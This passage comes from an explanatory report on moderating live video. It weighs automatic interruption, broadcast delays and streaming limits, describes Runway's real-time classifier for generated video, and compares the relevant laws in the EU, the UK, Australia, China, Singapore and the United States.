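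Isolated mistakes do much less harm if the software removes only the rejected segments instead of ending the stream. An hour contains 3,600 one-second segments. If the software wrongly rejected one in 1,000, viewers would lose an average of 3.6 seconds an hour. If it ended the stream at the first rejection, and its errors were independent, it would cut off about 97% of harmless hour-long broadcasts.

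Clustered errors would do more damage. A filter that repeatedly classified the swimming lesson as nudity could remove most of the lesson, and viewers would not know why, because the relay skips segments without notice. An analyser that stopped working would have much the same effect, because the relay withholds any segment that lacks approval. A platform that used this design to enforce its own rules would therefore need to notify the broadcaster and have a reviewer check streams that lost many segments.

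### Delaying the broadcast

Freeman's filter in effect delays the broadcast very briefly while software censors it. Rosen ruled out a longer delay on Facebook Live in 2019 because of the number of broadcasts and the effect on user reports (The Weekend Leader, *AI couldn't catch NZ attack video streaming*, 2019).

His objection about reports is strong when viewers raise the alarm. With a 30-second delay, viewers would see and report an assault 30 seconds later. If the platform then took as long to respond as it would without the delay, they would watch the same amount of violence, and the only effect would be a later call for help.

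The calculation changes if software examines the video before the delay. A system that analyses 20-second clips in 0.4 seconds, as ByteDance's live classifier did, would return a score within 20.4 seconds of the start of a violation. If it recognised the violation in that first clip, a 30-second delay would let the platform stop the broadcast before anyone saw it, but would leave less than ten seconds for a reviewer. Allowing two minutes for human review would require a delay of about 2 minutes 20 seconds.

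The number of broadcasts would also matter less, because reviewers would only have to look at streams the software flagged. But a delay of a minute or two would probably have made little difference in Christchurch, where neither software nor viewers raised an alarm during the broadcast.

Delays also disrupt harmless streams. If a pupil asks the swimming teacher a question, the answer will arrive at least 30 seconds late, and the teacher may already have moved on. A friend trying to calm someone in a suicidal crisis would face the same delay.

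Platforms could reserve delays for the streams or viewers that need them most. New broadcasters could start with a short delay, or children could receive a delayed and filtered version while adults watched in near real time. If the broadcaster's friends had no delay, they could still report a problem quickly. A platform could also start delaying a stream for strangers once its score passed the alert threshold, although viewers would notice the pause.

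### Limits on who may stream

Platforms can also decide in advance who may broadcast. TikTok sets a higher minimum age for some features and can temporarily suspend an account's access to others. In the first quarter of 2026, it banned 530,510 broadcasters from LIVE across eight countries in the Middle East and Africa, according to Identity Magazine.

A limit based on past violations is useful against people who repeatedly break the rules. It requires no analysis of the current video, so it can prevent harm that software would detect too late. However, it does not stop someone with a clean record, and it carries over earlier mistakes. If software wrongly ended a person's last three streams, a rule that counted those interruptions could bar the person from starting a fourth.

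Age requirements and minimum follower counts apply even to people who have never broken a rule. They reduce the number of streams a platform has to check, but can also exclude a witness who has never needed to go live before. Diamond Reynolds' broadcast mattered because of what it showed, and the size of her previous audience would have been a poor guide to its value. A platform could reduce this problem by letting new users stream to friends straight away and requiring more history before it recommends them to strangers.

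### When software also makes the video

Automatic interruption is easier to defend when the stream doesn't show real events. Runway, a company that makes AI video generators, has designed and tested a moderation system for video that a model creates while the user watches. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes the system as preparation for models that Runway planned to release in the following months.

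Runway first checks the user's request and any picture or video that comes with it. If these pass, the model starts generating the stream, and Runway sends frames from it to a classifier called CoPE-B. CoPE-B has about 25 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each calculation, which makes it faster than a model that uses all of them. A check takes less than half a second on average. If the classifier finds prohibited content, the system halts the stream without asking a reviewer. The system checks the complete video again before the user can download or share it, because frames that look harmless separately may break a rule together.

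In Runway's tests, the check on the user's request stopped most of the worst material. Some borderline requests got through and produced glimpses of prohibited content, such as nudity, before the stream stopped. Ordinary streaming platforms have no such check, because broadcasters don't describe in advance what they will show.

A wrongful stop also does much less harm on Runway's system. The user can change the request and try again, and there is usually no audience waiting. The stop doesn't prevent a witness from documenting an event or cut someone off from a friend during an emergency. In the earlier comparison, where a wrongful cut counted as 100 units of harm and review took two minutes, software needed to be 82.5% sure before cutting immediately. If a wrongful cut counted as 2 units, the threshold would fall to about 4.5%.

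McDowell doesn't give a false-stop rate, so we don't know how often the system would interrupt harmless work. Repeated stops could make the generator useless for someone creating a medical film or an artistic nude, if Runway's rules allowed either. A false stop would be more disruptive if a performer were using the generator in front of a live audience, because trying again would mean stopping the show.

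## What do the laws require of platforms that carry live video?

Runway can stop a stream on weak evidence because a mistake does its users little harm. Public platforms also have to consider the law. A fine for leaving an attack online encourages them to cut streams early, while a duty to explain and reconsider every cut makes wrongful cuts more expensive. But none of the main rules in force in December 2026 in the EU, the UK, Australia, China, Singapore or the United States expressly requires a person to approve an interruption before software carries it out.

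### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, lets platforms choose between software and human reviewers. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post, so the Act can't require a platform to scan every stream. Under Article 7, platforms that choose to scan don't lose their exemption from liability merely by looking for illegal content.

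The Article 6 exemption itself creates some pressure to act quickly. A platform isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it must act "expeditiously". It is unclear whether an alert that no reviewer has opened counts as knowledge. If it does, a platform that relies on alerts takes a legal risk whenever its review queue is long, and automatic interruption would reduce that risk.

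Three other articles deal with mistakes. Article 17 requires a platform to give the user a statement of reasons when it restricts content for being illegal or breaking its terms. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule the platform relied on, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. Demotion and withheld payments also count as restrictions, so a platform that drops a suspect stream from its recommendations must also give the broadcaster a statement. An alert needs no statement because it doesn't restrict anything, which gives the alert-only design a small administrative advantage.

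Article 15 requires platforms to report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible error rate. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. This breakdown could show, for example, that a classifier works well in Italian but badly in Maltese. The article doesn't require separate accuracy figures for live video, so TikTok can publish a single figure covering streams, comments and advertisements.

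Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform must reverse a wrong decision "without undue delay", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

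The DSA's clearest requirement for human involvement applies only after someone complains. Software can lawfully end a stream in a second, and the platform needs to involve a person only if the broadcaster objects. Even then, the required "supervision" may not mean that someone watches the recording and makes a fresh decision. An employee who approves hundreds of software recommendations an hour might satisfy the wording, though a regulator or court could reasonably find that this was not really supervision.

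Article 18 of the DSA also requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This would cover a streamed assault. It applies less clearly to a suicide threat, because attempting suicide is generally not a crime in EU countries, so whether the platform calls for help in those cases depends largely on its own policy.

### One hour to remove terrorist content

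The EU's terrorist-content regulation, which has applied since June 2022, sets a much firmer deadline. When a national authority issues a removal order, the platform must take the material down or block it across the EU as soon as possible, and within an hour at most. Platforms that persistently fail to comply can be fined up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention live transmissions of terrorist offences.

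A one-hour deadline is too long to protect a live audience. The Christchurch and Buffalo broadcasts both ended in under half an hour, so a platform that received an order in the first minute of either could have waited until the stream ended and still met the deadline. Authorities must normally give a platform 12 hours' notice of the procedure before sending it a first order, although they can skip this in an emergency. The orders are more useful for removing recordings and copies.

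Platforms can meet the deadline without automating, since a reviewer who opens an urgent case within two minutes has plenty of time to comply. Meeting it is harder for a small service with nobody on duty at night, which needs either a person on call or software that can act on an order unattended.

A separate part of the regulation applies to platforms that an authority has formally found to be exposed to terrorist content. These platforms must take measures against it, which may include automated detection, but the authority can't require them to use automated tools. Platforms that do use them need safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to avoid removing material that isn't terrorist content.

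This comes closer than Article 20 of the DSA to requiring human approval before removal, because a check can prevent a wrongful removal only if it happens first. But the regulation doesn't say that a person must verify each decision. A platform could argue that it complies by letting software act on near-certain matches, sending doubtful cases to reviewers and auditing a sample of the rest. That argument is stronger for copies of a known video than for a new stream.

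### What Ofcom proposed and then dropped

In the UK, Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* (June 2025) proposed that any service with live streaming should have both a way to identify user reports of imminent physical harm and human moderators "available at all times" to review streams and act in real time. According to the BBC's *Tech firms face demands to stop illegal content going viral*, the reporting measure would have covered every service that lets one user stream to many and risks showing illegal activity.

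In November 2026, Ofcom dropped its plan to require platforms to have human moderators for livestreams. It was "uncertain" that the measure would work, according to LBC's *Ofcom scraps plans to require platforms to have human moderators for livestreams*. Ofcom kept the reporting measure, which it called a step in the right direction, but admitted that platforms would need to do more.

The other proposals had mixed fates.

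| Measure | June 2025 proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of imminent physical harm | A dedicated way to report live streams | Going ahead |
| Human moderators for live streams | Available at all times | Dropped |
| Children's live streams | No comments, reactions, gifts or recording by viewers | Not going ahead |
| Previously unknown child abuse material | Some services to assess automated tools, and use them if effective | Some services must use them, probably from early 2027 |
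| Crisis protocol | A plan for surges of illegal content | Final decision in June 2026; plans due before 2 November |

Ofcom dropped the limits on children's streams because the government plans to ban under-16s from some social media from spring 2027 and to restrict live streaming by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, told LBC that the decision was "astonishing" when children risk being groomed into self-harm on live streams. The planned ban would not cover streams by adults, such as the TikTok self-harm broadcast of August 2026.

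That broadcast partly supports Ofcom's doubts about the moderator rule. TikTok's moderation team had the alert while the stream was running, so requiring someone to be available would not by itself have ended the stream sooner. A lone reviewer with a long queue would also count as available. Limiting how long the most urgent alerts can wait would address the delay more directly.

Still, the rule might have helped on services that have no reviewers at night. A dedicated reporting button achieves little if nobody reads the report until morning. Ofcom's existing code recommends that larger and riskier services give their moderation teams adequate resources and prioritise what they review, but it does not ensure that someone will be on duty whenever users can stream.

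Even if Ofcom had adopted the measure, platforms could have met their legal duties in other ways. According to the UK government's *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*, a company that follows all the relevant measures in a code is treated as complying with the corresponding legal duties, but it can use other measures if it can show that they work equally well. A platform could have argued that fast, accurate software worked as well as staff.

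Ofcom is pushing harder for automation. The Cyprus Mail's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* (2026) reports that the duty to look for unknown child abuse material will take effect only if Parliament approves it. Platforms would have to rely on classifiers to detect such material in new live video. Ofcom also plans to consult in 2027 on ordering certain services to use specific technologies, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*.

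Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) also favours speed. It recommends that services plan for a sharp rise in illegal or harmful content during a serious threat to public safety, and that some of them set up a dedicated contact channel for the police. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that Ofcom accepted that moderators might make more mistakes in a crisis but still considered the measure proportionate. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's guide, gives the deadline for having a plan in place. A police channel could have helped with the Christchurch recording, which Facebook took down within minutes of hearing from officers.

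### A swimming lesson cut by mistake

If a large platform's software mistakes the swimming lesson for nudity and ends the stream after ten minutes, neither the teacher nor the platform has broken the law, because swimsuits are legal and the platform acted under its own terms. The teacher's rights depend on which country's law applies.

| Question | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| What must the platform tell the teacher? | Which rule it applied, the facts, whether it used automation, and how to complain | No general duty to give reasons for a particular cut |
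| Who must hear a complaint? | Qualified staff must supervise the decision | The Online Safety Act doesn't specify a person |
| How quickly? | In a "timely" manner, with no fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Can an outside body review it? | Yes, a certified dispute body or a court | A court; Ofcom doesn't settle individual complaints |

In the EU, the platform must give the teacher the statement of reasons no later than the day the restriction takes effect. The teacher might read that software detected nudity ten minutes into the stream and ended it under the platform's nudity rule. The platform doesn't have to disclose the confidence score or the threshold, so the teacher wouldn't learn whether the score was 98% or 60%. But even from a short statement, the teacher could tell that the problem was the swimsuits and not, for example, the music playing at the pool.

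If the complaint fails, the teacher can take it to an independent dispute body under Article 21 of the DSA. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform pays the body's fees if the teacher wins. The decision doesn't bind the platform. Very small platforms are generally exempt from both the complaint and the dispute rules.

Compensation is less certain. Article 54 lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA, but an honest mistake by a classifier isn't necessarily a breach. If the platform explained the cut, handled the complaint properly and restored the recording, the teacher might have no claim under the DSA for the fees pupils wanted back. The claim would be stronger if the platform had given no reasons or left the complaint entirely to software.

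The UK rules help less in this case because they focus on illegal content. Section 21 of the Online Safety Act requires platforms to handle complaints from users whose posts they removed as illegal, and nobody claimed that the lesson was illegal. The section also covers complaints that a platform used automated detection in a way its terms didn't allow. The teacher could make that complaint, but the platform could reply that its terms let software end streams for nudity and that the software made a mistake.

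Data-protection law may fill part of the gap. In the EU and the UK, people can generally ask for human intervention when a decision made only by software has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. One interrupted lesson may not be significant enough, but a long suspension that cost a full-time streamer most of their income would be more likely to qualify.

The Act will give stronger protection to UK content on the largest services, known as Category 1. These services will be allowed to remove content only as their terms or the law allow, and will need a fast complaints process for journalism, which can include footage from ordinary users. They will also normally have to notify a recognised news publisher and hear its objections before removing its content. This is the closest UK law comes to requiring a check before removal, but it has exceptions and would not protect bystanders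 who film on their phones. Ofcom's *Accessible chapter summary* lists the code and guidance for Category 1 services as drafts for consultation.

A successful complaint can't bring back the live audience, so its main value in both places is to clear the teacher's record before the next stream. If the teacher streams every Tuesday, a decision within two days protects the next lesson from a penalty, but one that takes eight days comes too late. Even a quick reversal may not stop the same classifier from cutting the next lesson, because correcting one decision doesn't change how the software scores bare shoulders. Ofcom's code recommends that platforms try to stop software from removing the same content again after a successful appeal, which works for an uploaded file, but the teacher's next lesson will be a different video.

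### Australia, China, Singapore and the United States

Australia passed its law on abhorrent violent material in April 2019, three weeks after the Christchurch attack. Hosting and content services commit a crime if they recklessly fail to remove such material "expeditiously", and a company's fine can reach 10% of its annual turnover. The law doesn't define "expeditiously" as a specific length of time. If the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notifies a service about the material, a court will presume the service was reckless unless there is evidence to the contrary.

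The law covers only terrorist acts, murder, attempted murder, torture, rape and violent kidnapping, and only if the perpetrator or an accomplice made the footage. Diamond Reynolds' broadcast would fall outside it because she was a witness. This limit protects people who document violence, but a classifier may be unable to tell who is filming. Since the law penalizes companies for removing a perpetrator's footage too slowly but not for cutting off a witness's stream, a cautious company has reason to remove both.

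In China, the Cyberspace Administration's live-streaming rules, in force since December 2016, require services to have the technical means to block a broadcast immediately. Services must also keep a 60-day record of what users streamed and have staff to manage comments in real time. For entertainment and shopping streams, a 2020 notice from the broadcasting regulator set a minimum of one front-line reviewer for every 50 live rooms.

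A ratio like this is easier to check than Ofcom's proposed rule that moderators be available, but it doesn't guarantee a quick response. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of 50 rooms would return to the first one after 25 minutes, so the platform would still need software to decide which room to open next. China's rules therefore encourage both human review and fast interruption. They also apply to political speech that would be lawful elsewhere, and the same tools can cut off a stream of an assault or a protest within seconds.

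Under a law passed in November 2025, people affected by harms such as intimate-image abuse, stalking and harassment can ask Singapore's Online Safety Commission, which began operating in June 2026, to order a platform to take material down or restrict an account. An official decides whether to issue the order, but most live streams will have ended before the Commission can act. It is likely to be more useful against a recording that keeps circulating, or against someone who harasses the same person in repeated streams. The law also lets victims sue those responsible, including platforms in some circumstances.

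The United States leaves most of these choices to companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and separately protects good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material. A platform therefore faces little legal risk whether it leaves a stream up or cuts it. In July 2025 a New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss claims that families of the Buffalo victims had brought against social media companies. The judges disagreed about how far the protection extends to a platform's design and recommendations.

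Section 230 doesn't protect companies from federal criminal law. Federal law requires them to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. As with the EU's one-hour order, the deadline is far too long to interrupt a typical stream, so in practice it applies to recordings that remain after the stream ends.
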